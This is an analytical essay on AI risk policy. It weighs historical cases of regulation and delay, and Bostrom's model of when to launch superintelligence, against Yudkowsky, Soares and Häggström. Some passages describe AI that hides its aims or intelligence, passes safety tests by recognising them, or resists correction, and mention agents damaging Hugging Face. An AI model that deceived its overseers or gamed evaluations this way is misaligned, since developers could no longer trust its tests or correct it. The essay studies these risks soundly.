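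Narayanan and Kapoor think safeguards inside a model can prevent only some misuse. A salesman and a fraudster can ask a model for the same polite business email, so email filters and web browsers are better places to stop the fraud. They also oppose restricting powerful AI to a few trusted organisations, since this would be hard to enforce and a failure at one of those organisations could affect everyone.

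The case depends on slow change, as they partly acknowledged in November 2025 in *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. They wrote it with Lifland and others who had written *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI quickly becomes far more capable than people. Both sides agreed that AI able to match people at essentially everything would not be a normal technology if it arrived soon, but they disagreed about how likely that was.

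The record on software flaws gives Narayanan and Kapoor some support, because AI has helped defenders find an enormous number of flaws. But it also suggests that finding flaws isn't enough if the people who have to fix them are already overworked. Funding maintainers might do more for resilience than building another model that finds flaws.

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024), by Jamie Bernardi and colleagues, makes a case for adaptation that doesn't depend on slow change. As AI gets cheaper, more people can build or obtain a dangerous model, so restrictions on leading developers eventually stop working. Society then has to avoid harmful uses, defend against them and remedy the damage. For example, the law can punish fraudsters who imitate a relative's voice, banks can check large payments by a second route, and insurers can refund victims. Restrictions are still useful on this view,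 mainly because they give people time to build the other protections.

MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, are more worried about running out of time. They argue that AI able to do research could produce a century of technological progress in less than a decade, while people and institutions would still make decisions at about the same speed as before. If the century after 1925 had been squeezed into ten years, they write, the Cuban Missile Crisis, in which the United States and the Soviet Union came close to nuclear war, would have lasted 31 hours. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations, later wrote that a decision within 24 hours would probably have been quite different and much riskier.

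If technological change became ten times faster, a regulator that takes five years to notice a harm, trace it and stop it would face as much change in that time as we would now expect in 50 years. Narayanan and Kapoor would reply that inventions do little harm until people adopt them, and that adoption would remain slow. That reply is good for an AI tutor or an accounting program, but weaker for a biological weapon, which can do enormous harm even if only one group uses it.

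Better AI might help people adapt faster, so some problems could perhaps wait until it arrives. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept this for some problems but argue that others will arise too early to wait. An AI model might help someone design a dangerous virus before another model can help design the vaccine, and a factory would still need time to produce the doses.

Other problems get harder to solve while people wait. Institutions take years to build, and early decisions set precedents. Some agreements are also easier to reach while nobody knows who will benefit. If two countries are equally likely to lead in AI, both have a reason to agree now to share power. Once one is clearly ahead, it has much less reason to do so.

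People could probably wait for better AI to clean up a contained, slow-moving pollutant, since a few years' delay would do little damage and rule out few options. Waiting also requires that people can trust the later AI. If the problem is misalignment, a more capable model with the same fault could make it worse.

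## What past technologies show

Both sides appeal to history. Supporters of waiting cite asbestos and leaded petrol, which companies kept selling for decades after the first warnings. Supporters of proceeding cite medicines that reached patients years late and the nuclear reactors Japan shut down after the Fukushima accident. The examples are mostly accurate, but people often conclude too much from them. Asbestos, for instance, is better evidence that governments react slowly to warnings than that they should have demanded proof of safety in 1879.

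### Asbestos, leaded petrol and CFCs

The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (two volumes, 2001 and 2013) collects histories of hazards that people mostly failed to control in time. Each history gives the date of the first credible warning and describes how people responded.

Companies began mining asbestos in Canada in 1879 and soon put it into more than 100 products. In 1898 Lucy Deane, a British factory inspector, reported that the dust was injuring workers' lungs. A year later a London doctor saw a 33-year-old patient who said that the other nine people from his workroom were dead. Gee and Greenberg write in *Asbestos* that nobody checked his story. A British government study in 1930 found that 66 per cent of those who had worked with asbestos for at least 20 years had asbestosis, a scarring of the lungs. Britain introduced dust controls in 1931 but had prosecuted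 only two offenders by 1968. Britain and the European Union banned asbestos completely in 1998–99. By then researchers expected it to kill 250,000 to 400,000 people in the EU over the next 35 years.

The century-long gap between warning and ban is slightly misleading, because Deane warned about lung damage, whereas most of the expected deaths are from cancer. Strong evidence for lung cancer came in 1955, when the epidemiologist Richard Doll found ten times the normal risk among long-serving workers. Evidence for mesothelioma, a cancer of the lining of the chest or abdomen, followed in 1960. So governments took about 40 years to act fully on the evidence of cancer. Even that shorter delay did great harm. A study for Greenpeace estimated that if the Netherlands had banned asbestos in 1965 instead of 1993, it would have had 34,000 fewer victims than the 52,600 expected.

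Gee and Greenberg partly explain the delay by how slowly the harm appeared. Asbestos diseases take 10 to 40 years to develop, and factories were gradually becoming less dusty. When evidence of harm arrived, companies could blame past conditions and claim that current ones were safe, which nobody could refute for another few decades. A developer that replaces its AI models every few months can make the same argument about any harm that is slow to appear.

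Asbestos had benefits too. A writer in 1919 claimed it could have saved 95 per cent of the 2,216 people killed in theatre fires in the 1870s and 1880s. But American oil refineries were already using mineral wool for insulation in the 1940s, so for some uses an earlier ban would have sacrificed little.

Leaded petrol is a better example for supporters of waiting, because experts objected before most people had been exposed. General Motors had found that a lead compound stopped engines from knocking, and in 1922 a chemist warned the US Public Health Service that lead dust would collect in busy streets. Thomas Midgley, the company's chief chemist, answered that the average street would probably have no detectable lead, though he admitted nobody had done any experiments. In October 1924, five workers at one plant died of lead poisoning and 35 others developed severe neurological symptoms.

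The government called a conference on leaded petrol in May 1925. Needleman and Gee call it a "one day trial" in *Lead in petrol 'makes the mind give way'*. Several public-health scientists wanted the industry to prove that leaded petrol was safe, while the industry wanted them to prove that it was dangerous. The manufacturer then suspended sales while a committee investigated.

This pause for research failed. The committee had seven months and examined 252 people, mainly garage workers and drivers. It found no good grounds for a ban but asked for long-term studies, which the government never carried out. For the next 40 years, the industry paid for all the research on the additive. Even if none of the 252 had shown a particular illness, the true rate could have been as high as 1.2 per cent, equivalent to well over a million Americans. The committee also could not have detected the most important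 harm, damage to children's brains.

American regulators began to limit lead in petrol in 1973 and finished removing it in 1995. Lead in the average American child's blood fell from 13.7 micrograms per decilitre in 1976 to 2.0 in 2000. In July 2021, Algeria became the last country to stop selling leaded petrol. The United Nations Environment Programme's press release *Era of leaded petrol over* (2021) estimates that ending its use prevents more than 1.2 million premature deaths a year and saves $2.45 trillion. The money figure is less secure than the blood tests because, according to Dawn's *Leaded petrol runs out of gas, century after first warnings*, it comes from a 2010 study and depends partly on a fall in crime, which could have many other causes.

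Waiting would probably have had few drawbacks in this case. In 1921 Midgley drove to an engineers' meeting on petrol mixed with 30 per cent alcohol and praised the fuel. Four years later, with money invested in lead, he and his superior told the public that no alternative existed. Alcohol was more expensive, but American government tests in 1933 found that a 20 per cent blend performed almost exactly as well as leaded petrol.

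Midgley also invented CFCs, and here demanding proof of safety would not have helped. CFCs were neither poisonous nor flammable, unlike several of the refrigerants they replaced, so they would have passed any test a regulator in 1930 was likely to set. The warning came in 1974, when the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland worked out that CFCs could destroy the ozone layer. In 1987 governments agreed to restrict them under the Montreal Protocol, which has since ended almost 99 per cent of the production and use of ozone-depleting substances.

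They did not wait for scientists to agree. Pielke notes in *Technological Chicken and Regulatory Egg* that the science became more uncertain in the late 1970s and early 1980s, and that a 1982 report from the US National Academy of Sciences suggested the threat might be smaller than people had thought. In 1985, British researchers reported the ozone hole over Antarctica.

| Technology | First warning | Main action | Estimated harm |
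|---|---|---|---|
| Asbestos | 1898 | British and EU bans, 1998–99 | 250,000–400,000 deaths expected in the EU |
| Leaded petrol | 1922 | US limits from 1973; end of sales worldwide, 2021 | 1.2 million early deaths a year prevented by ending it |
| CFCs | 1974 | Montreal Protocol, 1987 | 20 million skin cancers and 130 million cataracts avoided by acting |

The CFC figures come from slides by the Collaborative on Health and the Environment (CHE, 2013). They estimate harm avoided, so they are not directly comparable to the asbestos deaths.

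Of these cases, the response to CFCs best supports proceeding and adapting. Scientists predicted the damage from theory before they could measure it, a few companies made most of the product, and substitutes were available. Even so, scientists don't expect the ozone layer over Antarctica to recover until the 2060s. People noticed the harm from asbestos and leaded petrol early but failed to stop it. Anyone who proposes to deal with consequences as they appear has to explain why the response would be more like the response to CFCs than the responses to asbestos and leaded petrol.

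### Thalidomide and the cost of slower drugs

The sedative thalidomide went on sale in West Germany in October 1957, and doctors in many countries gave it to pregnant women for nausea. In November 1961 the paediatrician Widukind Lenz warned the manufacturer that it seemed to cause birth defects. The company withdrew it in Germany within about two weeks. By then it had harmed more than 10,000 children worldwide, many of whom died soon after birth.

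Adaptation was quick once someone had traced the birth defects to thalidomide, but tracing them took four years. In the United States, Frances Kelsey of the FDA had repeatedly refused to clear the drug because the company's safety data were poor. She had also read reports of nerve damage in adults. The United States had only 17 known affected births, some of them to women who took trial tablets or got the drug abroad. At West Germany's rate (perhaps 5,000 affected children in a population of 56 million), about 16,000 American children would have been affected.

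Kelsey did not know about the birth defects, but her demand for better evidence protected people from them. Supporters of waiting hope such demands will prevent other unforeseen harms. She was acting under the old law, however. The 1962 law's requirement for proof that drugs worked would not have kept thalidomide out, because the drug worked as a sedative.

In *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973), the economist Sam Peltzman found that companies had introduced more than 40 new drugs a year before 1962 and about 16 a year afterwards. He estimated how many would have appeared without the new law, and inferred their value from what people were willing to pay for earlier drugs. He concluded that the law harmed patients about as much as a 5 to 10 per cent tax on all their drug purchases, because they lost far more from missing good drugs than they gained from avoiding useless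 ones.

Peltzman's before-and-after comparison is open to doubt because the number of new drugs had begun falling before 1962. Chemists may have already made the easier discoveries, and thalidomide made companies everywhere more careful. Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas tried to separate these causes in 1978 by comparing the United States with Britain, which had looser rules. Between the early and late 1960s, the number of new drugs per dollar of research fell about sixfold in America and threefold in Britain. On those figures, other causes account for a large part of the American decline, but the law probably made it considerably worse.

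Later research measured effects on health directly. In 1992 Congress let the FDA charge drug companies fees and hire more reviewers, which made approval much faster. Philipson, Berndt and colleagues (2008) estimated that patients gained 140,000 to 310,000 years of life from getting drugs sooner. As an extreme upper limit on the harm, they assumed that faster reviews caused all the years of life lost to drugs later withdrawn as unsafe, about 56,000. Even on the least favourable figures, the net gain was about 84,000 years of life.

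This is good evidence that delay kills people, but not that governments should stop requiring drug tests before approval. Companies still had to meet the same standard of proof, and the FDA reviewed their evidence sooner. Faster review also carried some risk, as Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn reported in the same year that drugs approved just before a review deadline had more safety problems later.

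### Japan's reactors after Fukushima

In March 2011 a tsunami disabled the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant, and three of its reactors melted down. Within 14 months Japan had shut all its other reactors. Power companies burned more imported fossil fuel instead, and electricity prices rose by as much as 38 per cent in some regions.

The economists Matthew Neidell, Shinsuke Uchida and Marcella Veronesi studied whether the higher electricity prices caused deaths. Prices had risen by different amounts across regions because some had relied on nuclear power more than others. The economists used these differences to estimate how much less electricity people in 21 large cities used as prices rose, and how much more often people died in very cold weather as a result. They concluded that higher prices caused at least 1,280 deaths from 2011 to 2014. An earlier estimate put deaths from the evacuation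 around the plant at 1,232. No deaths from radiation were known at the time, though one projection was that it would eventually kill about 130 people.

The figure of 1,280 deaths from higher prices covers only 21 cities, which contain 28 per cent of Japan's population. It is smaller than the sum of 1,232 and 130, but if the rest of the country suffered equally, higher prices killed about 4,600 people. The study also leaves out deaths from the additional air pollution.

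The estimate is open to doubt because fuel prices and exchange rates also affected electricity bills, and the government was urging people to save power at the time. *Energy Saving May Kill* (He and Tanaka) found that these campaigns increased deaths on very hot days, mainly because people used less air conditioning. The effects of price and of the campaigns are hard to separate, though the shutdown contributed to both.

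A more serious problem is that the study compares deaths from the shutdown with deaths from an accident Japan could no longer prevent. Japan shut its other reactors to prevent another accident, so the deaths from the shutdown should be compared with the deaths it could be expected to avert. During the crisis, officials had considered a worst case in which they would have to evacuate greater Tokyo, home to about 35 million people. If those people had died at the same rate as the roughly 150,000 who left the area around Fukushima, about 290,000 would have died. To offset the 4,600 deaths from the shutdown, it would have had to remove about a 1.6 per cent chance of such an accident. That is a high probability for a few years of operation, and Japan could have inspected its reactors in turn instead of closing them all. I therefore think the study is still evidence against the full shutdown, though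 weaker evidence than its headline figures suggest.

### How often are alarms false?

Single cases can't show which mistake is more common. Hansen and Tickner tried to find out by collecting 88 alleged examples of needless regulation. They searched the literature for terms such as "over-regulation" and "health scares" and interviewed experts from universities, industry, campaign groups and think tanks. Most of the cases came from a few books critical of regulation. They then checked each case against reviews by scientific bodies.

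| Verdict | Cases |
|---|---|
| The risk was real | 28 |
| Scientists have not settled the question | 32 |
| Nobody regulated it | 11 |
| Critics had looked at only part of the risk | 7 |
| The precaution created or threatened another risk | 6 |
| Genuine false alarm | 4 |

The four false alarms were the sweetener saccharin, food irradiation, a maize disease and the 1976 swine flu. In an earlier version of the review, *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health* (2007), Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner concluded that fear of false alarms is not a reasonable argument against the precautionary principle.

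That conclusion is too strong. Cox (2007) objected in *Regulatory False Positives* that the reviewers had classed some risks as real without evidence of actual or potential harm. In some cases they had treated a regulator's deliberately cautious assumption as fact, and in others a disputed statistical association as proof of a cause. The result also depends on how we count the unsettled cases. Four false alarms out of all 88 cases is less than 5 per cent, but four out of the 32 settled cases is 12.5 per cent. If half the unsettled cases turned out to be false alarms, the figure would be 31 per cent.

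The definition also excludes some harmful mistakes. Bendectin, a drug for nausea in pregnancy, doesn't count because it is among the 11 cases that nobody regulated. Its American manufacturer withdrew it in 1983 because of lawsuits over birth defects, although the evidence did not show that it caused them, and women lost a useful drug for 30 years. The list also has no examples of a good medicine that was merely approved late, which was Peltzman's main concern.

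Still, the review is a useful check on lists of alleged false alarms. Critics of regulation had good reason to choose convincing examples, yet 28 of the ones they chose, including acid rain and damage to the ozone layer, turned out to be real dangers.

Of the four genuine false alarms, only food irradiation involved holding back a new technology. In the swine flu case, the cautious policy was to use a new product on a huge scale. After a new strain infected soldiers at an American army base and one died, President Gerald Ford decided to vaccinate the whole population. About 40 million people had the vaccine, but the epidemic never came. Roughly one in 100,000 to 200,000 of those vaccinated developed Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disease, compared with fewer than one in a million other people. That implies about 200 to 400 cases. One adviser had suggested making the vaccine and storing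 it until the danger was clearer, which would have preserved the option to wait, but others thought distribution would then take too long.

### Asilomar and mirror life

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms. Some worried about accidentally creating, for example, a gut bacterium that carried genes from a cancer virus. In July 1974 Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to postpone experiments that put genes for toxins or new kinds of antibiotic resistance into bacteria, or that joined DNA from animal viruses to DNA that could copy itself inside bacteria. As far as anyone knows, researchers complied.

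The pause lasted about seven months, roughly as long as the investigation of leaded petrol. In February 1975 some 140 people, mostly scientists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California and replaced the pause with graded precautions. Scientists could do the safest experiments in an ordinary laboratory, but riskier ones required sealed rooms or weakened bacteria that could not survive outside. A few experiments remained off limits. In 1976 the US National Institutes of Health set conditions for its grants based on these precautions.

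Researchers then tested some of the feared scenarios. In a high-security laboratory, they put DNA from a mouse tumour virus into bacteria, exposed mice to the bacteria, and found them far less infectious than the virus. The institutes relaxed the rules from 1978, and by the early 1980s most experiments were exempt. In 1982, patients began using human insulin made by modified bacteria.

The pause in some recombinant DNA experiments before the 1975 Asilomar conference shows that a pause can end, which critics of pauses often doubt. It ended well because scientists had agreed on narrow terms, did the necessary research and loosened the rules when the results were reassuring. The danger turned out to be much smaller than some had feared, so the case doesn't show that the pause prevented a disaster. James Watson, who had signed the letter calling for the pause, later considered the alarm needless.

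Conditions were also unusually favourable. The field was small, most of its members depended on public grants, and few had products to sell. Berg wrote in 2008 that scientists should act early, because it would be too late once company researchers dominated a field. Companies already dominate advanced AI development. Dangerous experiments are also harder to list in AI, because training a more capable general-purpose model may produce useful and dangerous abilities together.

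Mirror life is closer to the Asilomar case. The molecules of living things have a handedness, like gloves, and nearly all proteins are built from left-handed components. A mirror bacterium would be built from the opposite forms. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in the journal *Science* that such bacteria might evade the immune defences of people, animals and plants, and that few natural predators could control them. They thought building one was at least ten years away. Some of them had worked towards mirror cells before changing their minds.

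They recommended that nobody try to create mirror bacteria unless compelling evidence emerged that it would be safe. This is a nearly pure case of waiting for safety, and it gives up fairly little. Researchers could continue making mirror-image molecules, which may be useful as long-lasting drugs, and no business depends on mirror bacteria. It is difficult to decide where to stop, because better tools for making the molecules would also bring researchers closer to making a living mirror cell. The warning shows that people can sometimes identify a serious danger by reasoning about it before the technology exists, but it remains to be seen whether they can maintain the restraint for decades.

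### Driverless cars

Researchers have estimated in advance how delaying driverless cars would affect road deaths. In *The Enemy of Good* (2017), Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, compared allowing the cars once they were 10 per cent safer than human drivers with waiting until they were 75 or 90 per cent safer. They modelled 500 possible futures, varying how fast the cars improved and how fast people adopted them. Early release saved more lives in most futures over 15 years and in nearly all of them over 30. In some futures, waiting led to more than half a million additional deaths.

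Few of those lives are saved in the first years. If driverless cars did 10 per cent of all driving and were 10 per cent safer, they would prevent about 400 of 40,000 annual deaths. Most of the lives are saved later, because cars introduced earlier spread sooner and keep improving. The result therefore depends on the public continuing to accept the cars after they have killed people.

It also assumes that the regulator knows the cars are 10 per cent safer. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Susan Paddock had calculated that a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95 per cent confidence, that it was no more deadly than human drivers. Showing a small improvement would take billions of miles. A developer could hardly collect that evidence without putting the cars on the road.

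The road data on driverless cars are encouraging so far. A 2025 study by the driverless taxi company Waymo covered 56.7 million miles driven without a human. Compared with human drivers in the same cities, its cars had 85 per cent fewer crashes causing serious injury or death and 92 per cent fewer crashes that injured pedestrians. By September 2025 the cars had driven 127 million miles, and the reduction in the most serious crashes was about 90 per cent. Waymo's own staff did the analysis, but the differences are too large for chance to explain. The data can't yet show how much the cars reduce fatal crashes, because human drivers would be expected to have only one or two in 127 million miles.

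Putting self-driving cars on the road has also revealed faults. In December 2025 Waymo recalled its software because cars had driven past stopped school buses, and in January 2026 one of its cars struck a child near a school in California, causing minor injuries. A software update can correct every car in the fleet, which makes this kind of problem unusually easy to fix, but a bad update could also affect every car.

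Waymo spent more than a decade on development, used human safety drivers, and expanded one area at a time. Its cars seem to have been much more than 10 per cent safer than human drivers by the time large numbers of people could ride in them. Waymo's record therefore does not test RAND's early-release policy. Its success is better evidence for gradual release than for either releasing early or keeping the cars off public roads until they were nearly perfect.

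Its rival Cruise shows how public acceptance can fail. In San Francisco in October 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car hit her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet while pulling over. California suspended the company's permits, saying the cars were unsafe and that Cruise had withheld information about the dragging. Cruise withdrew its driverless cars across the country, and its owner, General Motors, stopped funding the taxi business in December 2024 after spending more than $10 billion on it.

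Regulators can't rely on learning from use if a company hides what happened. That was a reason for the suspension even if, as supporters of proceeding might say, people overreacted to one crash while human drivers were killing far more people. California removed one operator that it no longer trusted but did not ban the technology, and Waymo continued to expand.

### What the historical record leaves out

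People usually choose historical cases because of how they ended. The European Environment Agency set out to study late responses to real dangers, so we can't learn from its volumes how often early warnings prove correct. A book about 20 correct warnings would read the same whether scientists had also issued 980 mistaken ones or none. Hansen and Tickner write that the first volume's editors asked industry for examples of needless precaution but received none they considered suitable.

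Success stories have the same weakness. We remember that critics opposed the steam engine and the vaccine, but we forget the many inventions that they rightly opposed and that quickly disappeared. Technologies that regulation prevented are even harder to count, because nobody knows what they would have done. To compare the two policies fairly, researchers would need a list of technologies drawn up before anyone knew how they would turn out, along with the warnings made at the time, but none of the studies here had such a list.

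A better sample would still omit the worst outcome. Imagine 1,000 societies that each adopt a technology with an even chance of killing everyone in them. About 500 survive, and historians in each find that the technology has never caused a catastrophe, just as they would if it had been harmless. Near misses are more informative because people survive to record them, but only if those involved notice how close they came and tell others.

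## When the harm could be the death of everyone

Recalls, lawsuits and repairs all require somebody who is still alive to carry them out. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on the dangers of advanced AI, argue that trial and error would fail with superintelligence for this reason. Their argument is roughly:

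1. A superintelligent AI whose aims conflicted with ours could kill or overpower everyone.
2. Until such a system exists, developers can test their safety methods only on weaker ones.
3. Methods that work on weaker systems may fail on one that can resist correction.
4. If they fail, nobody will be able to try again.

So the methods have to work on the first attempt that matters. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to launching a space probe, which engineers can test on the ground but can't bring back for repairs.

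Suppose engineers have a 10 per cent chance of getting a new machine right at each attempt. If they can try 20 times, they have an 88 per cent chance of succeeding at least once, but if the first failure kills them, their chance is only 10 per cent.

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) writes that Yudkowsky and Soares instead want governments to impose a worldwide ban, with no end date, on advanced AI, the computing infrastructure behind it and research into better algorithms. He reads them as wanting people to build superintelligence eventually, after a very long delay.

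Yudkowsky and Soares think disaster is almost certain if anyone builds superintelligence soon. The argument about first attempts doesn't depend on that claim, because someone who puts the risk at 10 per cent can still accept that there would be no second try.

### Would weaker systems give warning?

The usual reply is that capability arrives gradually. Developers will build many AIs that couldn't overpower humanity before anyone builds one that could, and people will learn from the weaker ones what goes wrong while they can still fix it. The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 is some evidence for this, because AI agents did damage without being able to threaten humanity, and investigators could study what happened. Bostrom adds that an early pause might prevent this learning. If hardware and algorithms kept improving during the pause, AI could advance explosively afterwards, before people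 had a chance to get used to weaker systems.

Gradual progress helps much more if failures are visible. Suppose developers could reach a dangerous level of capability in one large step, with a 20 per cent chance that their safety methods stop working, or in 20 small steps, with a 1 per cent chance at each. If they notice and repair every early failure, only a failure at the last small step can kill anyone, so the risk is 1 per cent instead of 20. If the failures stay hidden, the small steps add up to a risk of about 18 per cent, almost as high as that of the large step.

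A misaligned system might well hide its faults, since developers would try to remove any they saw. In *Full speed ahead!*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström criticises Amodei for overlooking this. Amodei said on a podcast that if a company had "a country of geniuses in a datacenter", his phrase for very powerful AI, "we would know it". Häggström answers that a misaligned superintelligence might conceal both its aims and its intelligence, and that current models already show early signs of the awareness it would need to do this.

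Amodei also doubts predictions of AI behaviour from first principles, because neat theories about it so often turn out to be wrong. That is a fair reason to doubt that disaster is nearly certain. But as Häggström says, Amodei needs to explain why the theory would be wrong in humanity's favour.

Visible warnings help only if somebody acts on them. However gradual the progress, some system will be the first that could overpower everyone. Experience with earlier systems can lower the risk at that point, perhaps by a lot, but it can't provide a second attempt. How long people should wait therefore depends on how large the risk is and how quickly it is falling.

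### Surgery or Russian roulette

Some writers have compared building superintelligence to playing Russian roulette. Bostrom rejects the comparison because someone who refuses to play is safe, whereas everyone alive today will die if nothing changes, and about 170,000 people already die every day. He instead compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease. An operation might kill the patient immediately, but the disease will eventually do so anyway, and a successful operation would add many years of better health.

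Bostrom expects that an aligned superintelligence could cure diseases and reverse ageing. He assumes the average person now has 40 years left, roughly the difference between global life expectancy and the median age. After a successful launch, everyone would face the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07 per cent a year. At that rate, people would live another 1,400 years on average.

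Suppose the only choices are to launch superintelligence now or never, and launching has a chance *x* of killing everyone at once. Launching increases life expectancy if:

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

This holds whenever *x* is below about 97 per cent. If people would also enjoy each year twice as much, the limit rises to 98.6 per cent.

The 97 per cent depends almost entirely on the 1,400 years. If superintelligence extended people's remaining lives from 40 years to only 60, launching it would increase life expectancy only if the risk was below 33 per cent. The comparison also leaves out the most obvious alternative, waiting. A patient who expects a better surgeon next year may sensibly postpone an operation that would be worth having today.

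### A simplified rule for when to launch

Bostrom therefore asks how long to wait if safety research gradually reduces the risk. His formula is easier to understand if we simplify it by treating people as practically immortal after a successful launch.

Let *m* be the chance per year that a person dies of ordinary causes, *p* the chance that a launch would kill everyone, and *k* the rate at which research reduces *p*. Waiting a little longer has a cost, because the person may die before a launch that would have gone well. That cost is *m* × (1 − *p*) a year. Waiting also makes the launch safer, which is worth *k* × *p* a year. People should stop waiting when the two are equal, which happens when:

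*p* = *m* ÷ (*m* + *k*)

A remaining life expectancy of 40 years corresponds to an *m* of 0.025. The table shows the rule's recommendations for a starting risk of 50 per cent, alongside the results of Bostrom's fuller formula.

| Yearly fall in risk | *k* | Launch when the risk reaches | Wait under the simplified rule | Wait under Bostrom's formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.010 | 71% | None | None |
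| 10% | 0.105 | 19% | 9.1 years | 9.4 years |
| 50% | 0.693 | 3.5% | 3.8 years | 3.9 years |

The longest waits are justified when research progresses at a moderate rate. Very productive research brings a large improvement soon, so people don't have to wait long. If research is very slow, most of them would die before it helped, so they may as well take the risk now. Under the simplified rule, no rate of progress justifies waiting more than about nine and a half years if the risk starts at 50 per cent.

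A higher starting risk justifies a longer wait. With progress of 10 per cent a year, Bostrom's formula gives a wait of eight months if the risk starts at 20 per cent and almost 14 years if it starts at 80 per cent. His table gives 14.3 years for a starting risk of 95 per cent and progress of 1 per cent a year, but a reader who reprogrammed the model pointed out in the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that the answer should be about 31 years.

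Lifespan matters much less here than it did in the choice between now and never. The simplified rule in effect treats the 1,400-year lifespan as unlimited, which changes the wait by only a few months. But if superintelligence added only 20 years of life, the recommended wait under Bostrom's formula would rise from 9.4 years to about 19 in the middle row of the table, and from zero to about 74 in the top row.

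The model also overestimates how many people would die during a short delay. It assumes everyone has the same 2.5 per cent chance of dying each year, but about 170,000 people actually die each day, or 62 million a year, which is less than 0.8 per cent of the world's population. Most people are young enough to survive a wait of ten years. If the risk falls by 10 per cent a year, using the actual death rate in the simplified rule raises the recommended wait from nine years to about 19. The right figure is somewhat lower, because the people alive today will die at a higher rate as they age, but correcting the death rate alone still adds years to the wait.

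### Discounting, quality of life and caution

In the basic model, discounting future benefits favours waiting, because most of the benefit of a launch is centuries away. At a discount rate of 3 per cent a year, a life expectancy of 1,400 years counts as only about 33 years, and the present 40 counts as about 18. Launching immediately is then better than never launching only if the risk is below about 44 per cent, compared with 97 per cent without discounting.

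A better quality of life after the launch has the opposite effect, since every year of delay is a year without it. If the improvement is large enough, discounting becomes a reason to hurry. But even an infinitely good life would not always justify launching at once, because people would still want to improve their chance of reaching it. With a starting risk of 50 per cent, safety progress of 10 per cent a year and a 3 per cent discount rate, they should wait about three and a half years.

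Bostrom also allows for the possibility that people value the hundredth extra year of life less than the first. The next table shows his results for a starting risk of 50 per cent.

| Assumptions | Risk falls 1% a year | Risk falls 10% a year | Risk falls 50% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic model | No wait | 9.4 years | 3.9 years |
| 3% discount rate | 29.1 years | 11.3 years | 3.9 years |
| 3% discount rate, life twice as good | No wait | 6.7 years | 3.2 years |
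| The same, with extra years worth gradually less | 4.4 years | 8.4 years | 3.6 years |

Bostrom concludes that even substantial aversion to risk doesn't radically change his results. I doubt that he tested high enough levels of it. Under his middle setting, which he takes from research in health economics, a person would accept a 40 per cent risk of dying today in return for doubling their remaining lifespan, a trade that many people would surely refuse.

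Suppose someone would accept at most a 10 per cent risk of death to double their remaining lifespan, and feels the same about each further doubling. Going from 40 years to 1,400 takes about 5.1 doublings, and 0.9 raised to that power is 0.58. If the choice is between now and never, this person should accept a risk of up to 42 per cent, which is still high but well below 97 per cent.

### "Swift to harbor, slow to berth"

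The discussion so far has assumed that the risk falls at a steady rate. Bostrom thinks it would fall fastest just after developers had built a system capable of superintelligence but before they deployed it widely. Researchers could then examine the real system instead of guessing about it, and use it to help with their work. After a year or so they would have made the easiest improvements, and progress would slow.

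In one of his scenarios, the system already exists, and the risk falls at a rate of 70 per cent a year for about four months, 25 per cent for the next year, 5 per cent for the five years after that, and 2 per cent from then on. If the risk starts at 50 per cent, the best pause lasts 1.3 years, by which time the risk is about 26 per cent. Waiting longer would reduce it further, but too slowly to make up for the deaths and lost benefits during the wait.

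This is the reasoning behind his slogan "swift to harbor, slow to berth", which means building the system quickly and pausing just before full deployment. In another scenario, the system would normally arrive in five years, with the risk falling by 5 per cent a year until then. If developers could speed up its arrival, the best course in the model would be to build it immediately and still pause for 1.3 years. With a starting risk of 50 per cent, they would launch five years sooner, but at a risk of about 26 per cent instead of 20.

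The slogan assumes that safety research will speed up that much once the system exists, and that developers can keep the system under control while they study it. Nobody has tested either assumption. Yudkowsky and Soares would say that the critical attempt begins as soon as the system exists, whether or not anyone has deployed it. Systems can do harm before deployment, as the agents that attacked Hugging Face did during a test.

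Bostrom also models safety tests, and finds that developers should launch sooner after good results and later after bad ones, rather than fix a date in advance. In his eight scenarios, tests move the average launch date by up to two years in either direction, and always leave people at least slightly better off. But he assumes that a system with a 30 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe fails each test 30 per cent of the time, whereas a real system that recognised tests could pass them all. Bostrom also points out that tests are useful only if decision-makers let the results change their plans.

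### Who gets counted

Bostrom says openly that he counts only people who are alive now, and he leaves the interests of future generations for later work. His approach treats human extinction as bad because eight billion people would lose the rest of their lives, and it gives no weight to the fact that nobody would live after them.

Häggström finds this restriction alarming, especially from Bostrom, who is known for emphasising the enormous number of people who might live in the future. He also objects that the model measures well-being and mostly ignores what people want. Many people want humanity to continue, and would be appalled to hear that a 20 per cent risk of killing everyone was worth taking for a very long life. His other objection is that Bostrom says nothing about consent, even though a surgeon, in Bostrom's own comparison, asks the patient first. Häggström would not require everyone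 to agree, but he thinks a solid majority of the world's population should agree before anyone builds superintelligence.

Bostrom answered similar objections in the discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. He wrote that he would not defend counting only existing people as the correct view, or as the one he would endorse all things considered, but he thinks its implications are worth knowing because it might be part of a more plausible view. He agreed that people's concern for their children and grandchildren favours waiting, but added that their concern for their parents and grandparents favours hurrying. On consent, he replied that the patient makes the final decision about surgery, but someone else can still analyse the options to help the patient choose.

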